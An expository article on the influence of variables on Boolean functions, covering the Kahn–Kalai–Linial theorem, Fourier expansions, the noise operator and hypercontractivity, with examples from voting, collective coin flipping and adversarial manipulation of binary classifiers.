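# The influence of variables on Boolean functions and adversarial attacks on classifiers

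## What is the influence of a feature on a classifier?

The influence of a variable on a Boolean function is the probability that flipping the variable changes the function's output. A Boolean function takes n bits and returns one bit. Examples include voting rules for two candidates, protocols by which a group of computers agree on a random bit, and classifiers that sort inputs into two classes using n yes-or-no features. In 1988 Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved in *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions* that if a function returns each answer on about half of its inputs, at least one variable has influence of order log n / n or more. By applying the theorem repeatedly, they also showed that some set of variables, whose share of the total shrinks to zero as n grows, can almost determine the output.

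For classifiers, the theorem seems to imply that someone who controls the right few features controls the decision, however the classifier is designed. Whether this interpretation is fair depends on what "controls" means and on how closely real features resemble the theorem's independent fair bits.

### Classifiers as Boolean functions

Suppose a spam filter checks an email for $n$ particular words. The email can be represented as a point $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ in $\{-1,1\}^n$, where $x_i = 1$ if word $i$ is present and $x_i = -1$ if it is absent. The filter is then a function $f: \{-1,1\}^n \to \{-1,1\}$, where 1 means "spam". The $2^n$ possible inputs are the corners of an $n$-dimensional cube, whose edges join corners that differ in one position. The Hamming distance between two inputs is the number of positions in which they differ, so a spammer who adds two of these words and removes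 a third moves the email a distance of three.

Influence is a probability, so it needs a distribution over inputs. The standard choice is the uniform distribution, which treats each feature as an independent fair coin toss. In social choice theory, where the features are votes, this is called the impartial culture assumption. O'Donnell (2021), in a textbook on the analysis of Boolean functions, grants that it "might seem somewhat unrealistic" for elections and suggests that it may describe the undecided voters. The assumption is plainly false for emails, since most words are absent from most emails and related words turn up together, but it allows exact calculation.

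Feature i is pivotal on input x if flipping it changes the output. With $x^{\oplus i}$ for x with its i-th bit flipped, the influence of feature i is

$$\mathrm{Inf}_i[f] = \Pr_x\left[f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\right].$$

Geometrically, the influence of feature i is the fraction of the cube's edges in direction i that join two inputs the classifier puts in different classes. The definition does not use the true label. If a word really does separate spam from legitimate mail, a good filter should give it high influence, and when flipping that feature changes the output, the change may well be correct.

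The total influence is the sum of all n influences. It equals the average number of pivotal features over random inputs, so it is also called average sensitivity.

The theory often relies on two properties of f, balance and monotonicity. A function is balanced if it takes each value on half of all inputs, though most theorems need only a looser sense of balance, in which it takes each value on at least some constant fraction of inputs. Without balance there is no useful lower bound on influence. A constant function has no influential variable, and the OR function, which returns +1 if at least one feature is +1, gives each variable an influence of only $2^{1-n}$. A function is monotone if its output never falls when an input bit rises. For example, a spam filter that counts words only as evidence for spam is monotone. A linear classifier with some negative weights is not monotone, but swapping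 the meaning of +1 and −1 for the negatively weighted features makes it monotone without changing any influence.

### Some influences worked out

The simplest balanced function is $f(x) = x_1$, which copies one variable. Flipping $x_1$ always changes the output and flipping any other variable never does, so $x_1$ has influence 1 and the others have influence 0. In the voting literature, this function is called a dictatorship.

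Parity is the product $x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n$, which is 1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd. Flipping any variable reverses the sign, so every variable has influence 1 and the total influence is n, the maximum possible.

In a majority of three, the first variable is pivotal exactly when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. Each influence is therefore 1/2. For a majority of n variables, with n odd, a variable is pivotal when the remaining n − 1 split evenly:

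$$\mathrm{Inf}_i[\mathrm{Maj}_n] = \binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2}\, 2^{-(n-1)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}.$$

With 101 variables this comes to about 0.08.

| Function | Influence of each variable | Total influence | Inputs on which some single flip changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single variable | 1 for $x_1$, 0 for the rest | 1 | all |
| Parity of n | 1 | n | all |
| Majority of 3 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 6 of 8 |
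| Majority of 101 | 0.08 | 8.0 | about 16% |

The last column does not follow the one before it. The majority of 101 has eight times the total influence of the single-variable function, and O'Donnell proves that no monotone function of 101 variables has more. Yet on 84% of inputs no single flip changes its output. When the count is 51 to 50, all 51 bits on the winning side are pivotal, and at any wider margin none is. The single-variable function has exactly one pivotal bit on every input. Because influence is an average over inputs, it can completely hide this difference, which matters a great deal to an adversary who attacks one input at a time.

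### Voters, coins and cheaters

The geneticist Lionel Penrose introduced influence in 1946 as a measure of voting power and noted the square-root value for majorities. John Banzhaf, a lawyer, rediscovered it in 1965 and sued the Board of Nassau County, New York, over a voting system that gave some towns no influence. The system, which O'Donnell sets as an exercise, weighted six votes 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 and required 58 to pass a motion. Any two of the three heaviest votes total at least 59, while one of them together with all three lighter votes totals at most 56. The rule was therefore a majority vote among the three heaviest, which each had influence 1/2, and the other three, including the one with weight 21, had influence 0. Similarly, the size of a feature's weight in a linear classifier can be a poor guide to how often the feature affects the output.

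Ben-Or and Linial (1985), in *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values*, brought the measure into computer science while studying how n players can produce one random bit that all of them can trust. Each player announces a random bit, and a fixed function f turns the n announcements into the result. Some players may cheat by waiting until the honest players have spoken and then announcing whatever suits them. Ben-Or and Linial looked for the f that keeps the result closest to a fair coin. They chose coin flipping because it is simple and because randomised algorithms for distributed computing use shared coins widely. A dictatorship is the worst choice, since one player decides the result. Majority is much better, and they found schemes that are better still. One of these is the tribes function, an OR of ANDs over small disjoint groups of players, in which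 each player's influence is only of order log n / n.

Several cheaters can act together, so Ben-Or and Linial needed a definition for sets of variables as well as for single ones. Let S be a coalition, a set of variables under one adversary's control. Draw all the variables outside S at random. Either they already settle the output, or the coalition can still decide it. The influence of S is the probability that the output is still open at that point. The influence of S towards an output b is the coalition's gain in the probability of b:

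$$\mathrm{Inf}^{b}_S[f] = \Pr[\text{S can still make the output } b] - \Pr[f = b].$$

The influences towards +1 and towards −1 add up to the influence of S. If f is exactly balanced, neither can exceed 1/2, because each output already has probability 1/2 without manipulation.

For a coalition of one variable, the influence towards each output is half the ordinary influence, because when the variable is pivotal, setting it by a fair coin toss would produce the desired output half the time anyway.

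In a majority vote among $n$ voters, a coalition of $t\sqrt{n}$ voters has influence of about $\Phi(t) - 1/2$ towards each output, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This is because the net total of the other votes fluctuates by about $\sqrt{n}$, and the coalition adds $t\sqrt{n}$ to one side. With 10,001 voters, a coalition of 100, which is 1% of the electorate, raises its side's chance of winning from 50% to about 84%, and a coalition of 200 raises it to about 98%. A small coalition can therefore nearly always secure the outcome it wants, even though a single voter has influence of only 0.008.

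### What the adversary can see and touch

Attacks on a classifier can differ from cheating in a coin toss. Four kinds of disturbance recur in the literature, and results about one often don't hold for another.

- Random noise flips each feature independently with some small probability δ. Nobody is choosing anything. The probability that the output changes is the noise sensitivity of f.
- A fixed-coalition adversary must choose which features to control before the input exists, and then has those features and no others. In Ben-Or and Linial's setting it sees all the other features before it sets its own. A weaker version must commit to the values in advance too.
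- A per-input adversary sees the whole input first and then changes a few features of its choice, up to some Hamming distance. It can pick different features every time.
- A data-poisoning adversary leaves the input alone and alters some of the examples from which a learning algorithm builds the classifier.

In an intermediate case, a cheating coalition can recruit its members one by one while the players are still announcing their bits, choosing each member based on the bits it has heard so far. Goldwasser, Kalai and Park, in *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited*, credit Ben-Or and Linial with showing that majority tolerates on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ cheaters even when they are recruited this way.

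Parity separates the four as sharply as any function can. Suppose there are 101 features and the adversary controls one of them. If it sees the other 100 first, it knows their product and can set its own bit to produce either output. If it must commit to a value in advance, it gains nothing, because the product of the other 100 bits is a fair coin, and multiplying a fair coin by a constant leaves it fair. The same holds if it controls 100 of the 101 bits and must commit to all of them, because the one remaining bit keeps the output 50–50. So whether the adversary has complete power or none depends on when it learns the rest of the input, and hardly at all on how many features it controls.

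A per-input adversary can reverse parity by flipping any one bit. Random noise is nearly as destructive. If noise flips each bit independently with probability 1%, the output of a 101-bit parity changes with probability $\frac{1}{2}(1 - 0.98^{101})$, or about 43%. At 50%, the noisy output would carry no information about the original.

In a monotone function, by contrast, a coalition that wants +1 can do no better than to set all its variables to +1, whatever the other variables are, so it gains nothing from seeing them first. The 84% in the majority example is the same whether the coalition chooses its votes before or after seeing the honest ones.

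Choosing different features for each input helps even against majority, but only by a constant factor. Filmus (2025), in *Introduction to Boolean Analysis*, asks how many of n coin-tossers someone must bribe to raise the probability of +1 from 1/2 to 2/3. Under majority rule, the answer is of order $\sqrt{n}$ whether the briber knows every toss or has to pick people blindly. With 10,001 tossers, the normal approximation gives about 43 bribes for the blind briber and about 22 for the informed one. The informed briber bribes only people who tossed −1, so each bribe shifts the total by 2, while a blind bribe shifts it by 1 on average.

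The informed briber is often realistic for classifiers, although it is, as Filmus says, "quite unrealistic" for people tossing coins. The author of a spam email sees every word of it before sending and can change whichever words are easiest to change. The fixed coalition better fits other situations, such as a supplier who provides three of a lender's forty data fields, or a compromised sensor in an array. Kahn, Kalai and Linial's theorem came out of the coin-flipping problem, so it applies most directly to the supplier and the sensor.

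### Two meanings of "influence" in machine learning

*Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2015) applies Banzhaf's measure directly to classifiers whose workings are hidden, to find which features drive their decisions. It starts from three requirements: a feature that never affects the outcome should score zero, relabelling features or their values should not change the scores, and scores should add up when disjoint sets of observations from the same class are pooled. Up to a constant factor, the only measure that satisfies all three is the number of times that changing the feature, with everything else fixed, changes the classification. When every feature has two values and the data set contains every possible input, dividing this count by the number of inputs gives $\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]$.

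Real data sets fall far short of that condition. Counting a flip requires both a record and its neighbour that differs only in the one feature, and Datta and colleagues point out that the neighbour may be missing from the data. An auditor who can query the classifier on invented inputs avoids this problem, but the measured influence then depends on which inputs the auditor chooses.

The influence of a feature is different from an "influence function" in machine learning, which estimates how a trained model, or its prediction on one test input, would change if a particular training example had slightly more weight or were absent. An influence function treats the whole training procedure as the function and varies a training example, whereas the influence of a feature is defined by keeping the trained classifier fixed and varying its input. Even if every feature has tiny influence, the classifier's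 behaviour could still depend mostly on a few training examples, so feature influences alone do not bound what an adversary can do by poisoning the training data.

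## How does Fourier analysis compute influence?

Influence is defined one feature at a time, by counting how often flipping that feature changes the function's output. This definition works well for a particular function, but it makes it hard to prove anything about all balanced functions. Fourier analysis rewrites the function as a polynomial, and each influence is then a sum of squared coefficients. The squares of all the coefficients add up to 1, so the influences constrain one another.

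Researchers were using this polynomial to classify Boolean functions by the late 1950s. O'Donnell writes in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2014) that its use in theoretical computer science seemed to wane until Kahn, Kalai and Linial's 1988 paper. In *KKL's influence on me*, Friedgut credits that paper's methods with shaping the whole field.

### A classifier as a polynomial

Take the OR of two features, which is +1 unless both features are −1. It equals

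$$\mathrm{OR}(x_1,x_2)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac12x_1x_2,$$

as substituting the four possible inputs confirms. Every function on the cube has a polynomial like this, in which no variable appears squared. To build it, pick an input $a$ and form the product of the factors $(1+a_ix_i)/2$ over all $i$. The product is 1 at $x=a$ and 0 at every other corner of the cube. Multiplying it by $f(a)$ and adding up over all $2^n$ choices of $a$ gives a polynomial that agrees with $f$ everywhere.

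Multiplying out the brackets leaves one term for each set $S$ of variables. Write $x_S$ for the product of the variables in $S$, with $x_\emptyset=1$, and $\hat f(S)$ for its coefficient. The Fourier expansion of $f$ is

$$f(x)=\sum_{S}\hat f(S)\,x_S .$$

Each product $x_S$ is itself a Boolean function, namely the parity of the variables in $S$. What makes these products useful is that any two different ones are uncorrelated. If we multiply $x_S$ by $x_T$, every variable that is in both sets appears squared and drops out, so what remains is the product of the variables in exactly one of the two sets. When $S\neq T$ there is at least one such variable. Since the features are independent, the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations, and each of those is 0 because each feature is a fair coin. Therefore

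$$\mathbb E[x_Sx_T]=\begin{cases}1 & S=T\\ 0 & S\ne T.\end{cases}$$

In other words, the products are orthonormal. The argument depends on both parts of the uniform-distribution assumption. The expectation factorises because the variables are independent, and the factors are zero because each variable is equally likely to take either value.

Because the functions $x_S$ are orthonormal, multiplying the expansion by $x_S$ and averaging removes every term except the one for $S$, so $\hat f(S)=\mathbb E[f(x)\,x_S]$. For a classifier with outputs ±1, this is the probability that $f$ agrees with $x_S$ minus the probability that it disagrees. In a spam filter, the coefficient of a single word therefore measures how much more often the verdict matches the word's presence than contradicts it.

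Squaring the expansion and averaging removes all the cross terms, which leaves Parseval's identity:

$$\mathbb E[f(x)^2]=\sum_S\hat f(S)^2 .$$

The left side is 1 for any classifier with outputs ±1. The squared coefficients, or weights, are then non-negative numbers that sum to 1, so we can treat them as a probability distribution over sets of features. The weight on the empty set is the square of the mean, since $\hat f(\emptyset)=\mathbb E[f]$. The rest of the weight is the variance:

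$$\mathrm{Var}[f]=\sum_{S\neq\emptyset}\hat f(S)^2=4\Pr[f=1]\Pr[f=-1].$$

An exactly balanced function has variance 1, and a constant function has variance 0.

### From coefficients to influences

To find the influence of feature $i$, compare the outputs with that feature set to +1 and to −1. Half the difference is the discrete derivative

$$D_if(x)=\frac{f(x^{i\to1})-f(x^{i\to-1})}{2},$$

where $x^{i\to b}$ is $x$ with its $i$-th bit set to $b$. The derivative is ±1 if feature $i$ is pivotal on $x$ and 0 if it isn't, so its square averages to exactly $\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]$.

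On polynomials, $D_i$ works like ordinary differentiation. It deletes $x_i$ from every product that contains it and sends every other product to zero. The coefficients of $D_if$ are therefore the coefficients $\hat f(S)$ for the sets $S$ that contain $i$, and Parseval's identity gives

$$\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]=\sum_{S\ni i}\hat f(S)^2 .$$

Adding this up over all features counts each set once for every member it has:

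$$\mathrm I[f]=\sum_S|S|\,\hat f(S)^2 .$$

Total influence is thus the average size of a set drawn at random according to the weights. It follows that if no product in the expansion has more than $d$ variables, the total influence is at most $d$, as Rothvoss (2025) shows in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, lecture notes that share their title with O'Donnell's book. A decision tree with at most ten yes-or-no questions on any path has such an expansion with $d=10$, because each leaf contributes a product of at most ten factors. The average number of pivotal features per input is therefore at most ten, even if each input has thousands of features.

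### Monotone functions

For a monotone function there is a much shorter formula. Raising a feature never lowers the output, so $D_if$ is always 0 or 1 and equals its own square. Its average is then both the influence of $i$ and the constant term of its expansion, which is $\hat f(\{i\})$. So

$$\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]=\hat f(\{i\})=\mathbb E[f(x)\,x_i].$$

If the classifier is monotone and the features are independent fair bits, an auditor can estimate a feature's influence from its correlation with the output, without comparing neighbouring records. This partly removes the difficulty that Datta and colleagues met in real data sets, where a record's neighbour may be missing. By a standard sampling bound, about 4,200 random inputs are enough to estimate one feature's influence to within 0.05 with 99% confidence, however many features there are.

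The shortcut fails badly for some other functions, such as parity, where every feature has influence 1 but every single-feature coefficient is 0. An auditor who looked only at correlations would conclude that no feature mattered. In general, $|\hat f(\{i\})|\le\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]$. The two are equal exactly when raising feature $i$ can change the output in only one direction, whatever the other features are. This holds for every feature of a linear classifier, even if some weights are negative.

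The formula also explains why, among monotone functions of 101 variables, none has a larger total influence than majority. Adding the single-variable coefficients gives

$$\mathrm I[f]=\mathbb E\big[f(x)(x_1+\dots+x_n)\big]\le\mathbb E\,\big|x_1+\dots+x_n\big| ,$$

and the two sides are equal only if $f(x)$ always has the same sign as the sum, which is the definition of majority.

### Majority of three in full

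Let $f$ be the majority of three features. It agrees with $x_1$ on six of the eight inputs, so $\hat f(\{1\})=6/8-2/8=1/2$, and by symmetry the other two single-variable coefficients are also 1/2. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ agrees with the majority only when all three features are equal, which happens on two inputs, so its coefficient is $2/8-6/8=-1/2$. The remaining coefficients are zero. Flipping all three features reverses the majority but leaves $x_1x_2$ unchanged, so agreements and disagreements cancel out. The same argument applies to the other pairs and to the constant term. The expansion is

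$$\mathrm{Maj}_3(x)=\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3)-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3 .$$

The four squared coefficients are each 1/4 and add up to 1, as Parseval's identity requires. Feature 1 belongs to two sets with non-zero weight, $\{1\}$ and $\{1,2,3\}$, so its influence is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. This matches the earlier direct count and equals the coefficient of $x_1$, as it does for any monotone function. The total influence is 3/2, because the three single-variable sets contribute 1/4 each and the set of size three contributes 3 × 1/4.

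The same calculation for other functions of three features shows how total influence depends on where the weight lies.

| Function | Weight on the empty set | Weight on single features | Weight on pairs | Weight on all three | Variance | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single variable | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 3/2 |
| Parity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
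| OR | 9/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 1/16 | 7/16 | 3/4 |

### A first lower bound on influence

In every row of the table, the variance is no larger than the total influence. This is true of all functions. Variance counts the weight of each non-empty set once, while total influence counts it $|S|$ times, and $|S|$ is at least 1. Hence

$$\mathrm{Var}[f]\le\mathrm I[f],$$

which is the Poincaré inequality on the cube. If $n$ influences add up to at least $\mathrm{Var}[f]$, the largest of them is at least $\mathrm{Var}[f]/n$. So an exactly balanced function has a variable with influence at least $1/n$. A classifier that flags 10% of inputs has variance 4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36 and therefore a variable with influence at least $0.36/n$.

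Bun (2022) gives a geometric version in *Influence and Stability*. If a set contains at most half the corners of the cube, at least as many edges leave the set as there are corners in it. For a classifier, this means that at least as many single flips cross the decision boundary as there are inputs in the rarer class.

The Poincaré inequality is weak when one class is much rarer than the other. O'Donnell gives a better bound, $\mathrm I[f]\ge2\alpha\log_2(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of inputs in the rarer class. For $\alpha=0.1$, it guarantees a total influence of at least 0.66 instead of 0.36. When the classes are balanced ($\alpha=1/2$), both bounds equal 1.

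### Why averaging does not reach log n / n

Kahn, Kalai and Linial's bound is larger than $1/n$ by a factor of order $\log n$. A sharper lower bound on the total influence of balanced functions can't close this gap, because a function that equals a single variable is balanced and has total influence exactly 1. This function still satisfies the theorem, since all of its influence is on that one variable. A proof must therefore show that if no variable has much influence, the total is at least of order $\log n$.

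The proof also has to use the fact that $f$ takes only two values. The function $g(x)=(x_1+\dots+x_n)/\sqrt n$ takes many values, so it is not a classifier. It has mean 0 and variance 1, and if we define its influences as the averages of $(D_ig)^2$, each is $1/n$. Parseval's identity and the influence formulas also hold for $g$, so they cannot by themselves prove that some influence exceeds $1/n$.

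An exercise in O'Donnell's book uses both facts to double the bound. Suppose $f$ is balanced and its largest influence is $M$. Let $W_1$ be the total weight on single features. All the other weight is on sets of at least two features, so

$$\mathrm I[f]\ge W_1+2(1-W_1)=2-W_1 .$$

Because $f$ is Boolean, $|\hat f(\{i\})|\le\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]\le M$ for each feature, so $W_1\le nM^2$. The total influence is also at most $nM$. Combining these bounds gives $nM+nM^2\ge2$, so $M\ge2/n-4/n^2$. If all influences are small, single features carry little weight, so most of the weight is on larger sets, where it counts at least twice toward the total influence.

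To reach $\log n/n$ this way, we would have to show that most of the weight is on sets of about $\log n$ features. The simple argument fails even for pairs. It shows that the coefficient of a pair is no larger than the influence of either member, but there are about $n^2/2$ pairs. If every influence is $2/n$, the bound on their total weight is about $(n^2/2)\times(4/n^2)=2$, which is useless because the weight of all sets together is only 1. Kahn, Kalai and Linial instead bounded the weight on all the small sets together with the hypercontractive inequality, which gives a lower bound on how much random noise shrinks a function that is zero on most inputs. The derivative $D_if$ is zero on most inputs when feature $i$ has small influence.

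### The noise operator

For a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1 and an input $x$, make a noisy copy $y$ as follows. Independently for each feature, keep $x_i$ with probability $\rho$, and otherwise replace it with a fresh fair coin toss. Since the coin restores the old value half the time, each feature actually flips with probability $(1-\rho)/2$. The noise operator $T_\rho$ replaces the value of $f$ at $x$ by the average of $f$ over the noisy copies:

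$$T_\rho f(x)=\mathbb E_y[f(y)].$$

Its effect on a product of variables is easy to calculate. The average of $y_i$ is $\rho x_i$, and the noise is independent across features, so the average of $y_S$ is $\rho^{|S|}x_S$. Averaging is linear, which means that the same factor applies to each term of an expansion:

$$T_\rho f(x)=\sum_S\rho^{|S|}\,\hat f(S)\,x_S .$$

For the majority of three with $\rho=0.8$, where each feature flips with probability 10%, this gives

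$$T_{0.8}\,\mathrm{Maj}_3(x)=0.4(x_1+x_2+x_3)-0.256\,x_1x_2x_3 .$$

At the input (1, 1, 1) the value is 0.944, so the majority of a noisy copy is still +1 with probability 97.2%. At (1, 1, −1), where a single flip can change the majority, the value falls to 0.656 and the probability to 82.8%.

The larger the set, the more noise shrinks its coefficient. With $\rho=0.98$, the coefficient of a single feature hardly changes, while the coefficient of a 101-bit parity falls from 1 to $0.98^{101} \approx 0.13$. The same factor appeared earlier in parity's noise sensitivity.

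Applying noise to the derivative gives a discounted form of influence, which O'Donnell calls the $\rho$-stable influence:

$$\mathrm{Inf}^{(\rho)}_i[f]=\sum_{S\ni i}\rho^{|S|-1}\hat f(S)^2 .$$

Every feature can have large ordinary influence at once, as in parity, but only a limited number can have large stable influence. If $\rho=1-\delta$, a Boolean function has at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon)$ features with stable influence $\varepsilon$ or more. For $\delta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, that is at most 200 features, even if the classifier has a million. In 101-bit parity, no feature reaches 0.05, because each has a stable influence of about 0.00003 at $\rho=0.9$. Rothvoss describes an alternative that ignores all sets with more than $d$ features, which leaves at most $d/\varepsilon$ features with influence $\varepsilon$ or more.

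### Outputs of 0 and 1, and two standard references

Constants in the literature often differ by a factor of 4 because authors write the outputs differently. Kahn and colleagues use outputs 0 and 1. Converting a ±1 function $f$ to $g=(1+f)/2$ halves every coefficient except the constant term, so it divides the weights by 4. The probability that a flip changes the output is the same for both, and therefore

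$$\mathrm{Inf}_i=4\sum_{S\ni i}\hat g(S)^2 .$$

For the majority of three, the weights of 1/4 become 1/16, and each influence is 4 × (1/16 + 1/16) = 1/2, as before. The variance of a balanced function falls from 1 to 1/4. The choice of convention doesn't affect whether a bound is of order $1/n$ or $\log n/n$, but mixing the two conventions in one calculation gives wrong constants.

De Wolf (2008), in *A Brief Introduction to Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Cube*, also uses outputs 0 and 1. The twenty-page survey is for theoretical computer scientists who want to learn these techniques. It begins with the expansion and Parseval's identity, and applies them to error-correcting codes and to learning a function from random examples. It then states the hypercontractive inequality, referring the reader elsewhere for the proof, and uses it to derive Michel Talagrand's slightly stronger form of Kahn,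 Kalai and Linial's theorem. The technical material ends by connecting influence with the degree of the polynomial. The noise operator and the hypercontractive inequality are the most important parts for a reader who wants a short path to the theorem.

O'Donnell's textbook covers far more, in eleven chapters with nearly 500 exercises. It proves the hypercontractive inequality as well as the theorem, and its analysis of the tribes function shows that the theorem's bound is of the right order. The chapters on linear threshold functions and noise stability can be used to study how random errors in the input affect a linear classifier. The 2021 edition corrects more than a hundred small errors but adds almost no new mathematics, so O'Donnell describes the book as a snapshot of the field around 2014. Rothvoss's notes, last changed in March 2026, follow the book closely and add some later results.

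The products $x_S$ are no longer orthonormal when the features are not fair coins. O'Donnell's chapter on generalised domains replaces each $x_i$ with a version shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. If the features are independent, products of these new variables are orthonormal, and Parseval's identity holds in the same form.

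## Why must every balanced function have an influential variable?

The Poincaré inequality does not rule out a balanced function in which no variable has influence much greater than 1/n. In all the examples Ben-Or and Linial examined, some variable had influence of order log n / n or more, and they conjectured that every balanced function has such a variable. Noga Alon, and independently Benny Chor and Mihály Geréb-Graus, improved the constant in front of 1/n but not the order. Kahn and colleagues proved the conjecture in 1988.

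### Statement of the theorem

There is a constant $c>0$, the same for all $n$, such that every function $f:\{-1,1\}^n\to\{-1,1\}$ satisfies

$$\max_i\,\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]\;\ge\;c\,\mathrm{Var}[f]\,\frac{\log n}{n}.$$

For balanced functions the variance is at least a constant, so the bound is of order log n / n. It weakens when one class is rare. A classifier that flags 1% of inputs has variance 0.04, which makes the guarantee 25 times smaller. (Logarithms here are natural unless they carry a base.)

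Kahn and colleagues in fact bounded all the influences together:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{Inf}_i[f]^2\;\ge\;c'\,\mathrm{Var}[f]^2\,\frac{(\log n)^2}{n}.$$

The second inequality implies the first, because a sum of $n$ squares is at most $n$ times the largest square, but it is also stronger. A function with one variable of influence $\log n / n$ and all the others near $1/n$ would satisfy the first inequality, but its squared influences would add up to only about $1/n$, which is too little for the second.

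The guaranteed influence is small in absolute terms. With a million features, (log n)/n is about 0.000014, so flipping a feature with that influence changes the output on about one input in 72,000. The theorem matters to an adversary mainly because it applies again after the first feature is fixed, which lets a coalition accumulate influence.

### The hypercontractive inequality

The proof measures functions by their p-norms, $\|g\|_p=(\mathbb E|g|^p)^{1/p}$, which never decrease as $p$ grows. The noise operator $T_\rho$ averages a function over noisy copies of its input, and averaging cannot increase a p-norm. Aline Bonami and William Beckner proved something stronger. After the noise, even the 2-norm is no larger than a lower norm of the original function:

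$$\|T_\rho g\|_2\le\|g\|_{1+\rho^2}\qquad(0\le\rho\le1).$$

This is the hypercontractive inequality. De Wolf gives the general form, $\|T_\rho g\|_q\le\|g\|_p$ whenever $1\le p\le q$ and $\rho\le\sqrt{(p-1)/(q-1)}$.

Take $\rho^2=1/3$, so that the right-hand side is a 4/3-norm. Such norms are usually awkward to compute, but not for a function whose only values are −1, 0 and 1. If $g$ is such a function and is non-zero with probability $t$, then $|g|^{4/3}$ averages to $t$, and $\|g\|_{4/3}^2=t^{3/2}$. Parseval's identity turns the left-hand side into a sum over sets, which gives

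$$\sum_S 3^{-|S|}\,\hat g(S)^2\le t^{3/2}.$$

Without the factors $3^{-|S|}$, the sum would be exactly $t$, so the noise leaves at most a fraction $\sqrt t$ of the weight of $g$. If $g$ is non-zero on one input in 10,000, at most 1% of its weight remains. A set of two features keeps a ninth of its weight under this noise, and smaller sets keep more, so sets of at most two features have at most 9% of the weight of $g$.

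If $g$ is non-zero on very few inputs, a noisy copy of one of them usually lands where $g$ is zero, so averaging over noisy copies almost flattens $g$. Noise shrinks the terms for single features and pairs only by a modest constant factor, but it shrinks the terms for large sets severely. Since noise almost flattens $g$, most of its weight must be on large sets.

An AND of ten features is 1 when all ten are +1 and 0 otherwise, so it is non-zero on one input in 1,024. Its polynomial is the product of the ten factors $(1+x_i)/2$, which spreads the weight equally over all 1,024 subsets of the features, so the average subset has five features. The noise leaves $(2/3)^{10}$ of the weight, or 1.7%, and the inequality allows up to 3.1%. ANDs come close to the limit, and the functions with the smallest known influences are built from ANDs.

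The inequality itself has a proof by induction on the number of features, and the hard part is a single feature. Cherniavsky and Rudra (2005), in *More on the influence of variables on boolean functions*, their notes of a lecture by Linial, work this case out. A function of one bit has the form $a+bx$, and noise changes it to $a+\rho bx$. After rescaling to $a=1$ and $|b|\le1$ (the case where $b$ is larger follows from this one), the claim for $p=1+\rho^2$ becomes

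$$\frac{(1+b)^p+(1-b)^p}{2}\;\ge\;(1+\rho^2b^2)^{p/2}.$$

Both sides begin with $1+\tfrac{p(p-1)}{2}b^2$ when expanded in powers of $b$. The remaining terms on the left are all non-negative, while those on the right can be grouped into pairs whose sums are never positive. The $b^2$ terms match because $p=1+\rho^2$, and for any smaller $p$ the inequality fails when $b$ is small.

### Proof of the theorem

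This proof extends O'Donnell's to functions that are not exactly balanced. We assume that $f$ is not constant, and write $V$ for its variance, $I$ for its total influence and $M$ for its largest influence.

**Apply the inequality to each derivative.** The derivative $D_if$ takes only the values −1, 0 and 1, and it is non-zero with probability $\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]$. Its coefficients are those of $f$ on the sets that contain $i$, with $i$ deleted from each set. Therefore

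$$\sum_{S\ni i}3^{-(|S|-1)}\hat f(S)^2\;\le\;\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]^{3/2}.$$

The left-hand side is the stable influence of feature $i$ at $\rho=1/3$. So a feature with influence 0.0001 has a stable influence of at most 0.000001.

**Add up over the features.** Each set appears once for every member, so

$$\sum_S|S|\,3^{-(|S|-1)}\hat f(S)^2\;\le\;\sum_i\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]^{3/2}\;\le\;\sqrt M\,I.$$

**Find weight on small sets.** Total influence is $\sum_S|S|\hat f(S)^2$, so sets with more than $k=2I/V$ features can carry weight at most $I/k=V/2$. The non-empty sets carry weight $V$ between them, which leaves at least half of the variance on non-empty sets of at most $k$ features. The factor $|S|\,3^{-(|S|-1)}$ takes the values 1, 2/3, 1/3 and so on, always decreasing. For all those small sets it is at least $k\,3^{-(k-1)}$, and the left-hand side of the last inequality is therefore at least

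$$\frac V2\cdot k\,3^{-(k-1)}=3I\cdot 9^{-I/V}.$$

**Compare the two bounds.** Dividing by $I$ gives $\sqrt M\ge3\cdot9^{-I/V}$. Squaring and taking logarithms to base 81 gives

$$I\;\ge\;V\left(\tfrac12+\log_{81}\tfrac1M\right).$$

If every variable of a balanced function has small influence, the total influence must be large. *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011) includes a bound of this kind as a separate theorem.

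The bound on $M$ is now a short calculation. If $M\ge1/\sqrt n$, there is nothing to prove, because $1/\sqrt n$ is larger than the bound we want. If $M<1/\sqrt n$, then $\log_{81}(1/M)$ is more than $\tfrac12\log_{81}n$. The total influence is at most $nM$, and so

$$M\;\ge\;\frac{V\log n}{2n\log 81}\;\approx\;0.11\,V\,\frac{\log n}{n}.$$

Only the first step requires the function to be Boolean. Each derivative of the earlier counterexample, $g(x)=(x_1+\dots+x_n)/\sqrt n$, is constant. All norms of a constant are equal, so hypercontractivity gives no improvement for $g$.

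The proof for the sum of squared influences, $Q$, differs only in the summation step. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds $\sum_i\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]^{3/2}$ by $\sqrt{IQ}$, and the same comparison then gives $Q\ge9I\cdot81^{-I/V}$. When $I$ is below $\tfrac12V\log_{81}n$, $Q$ therefore exceeds $9V/\sqrt n$, far more than the theorem requires. Otherwise, Cauchy–Schwarz gives $Q\ge I^2/n$, which is at least of order $V^2(\log n)^2/n$.

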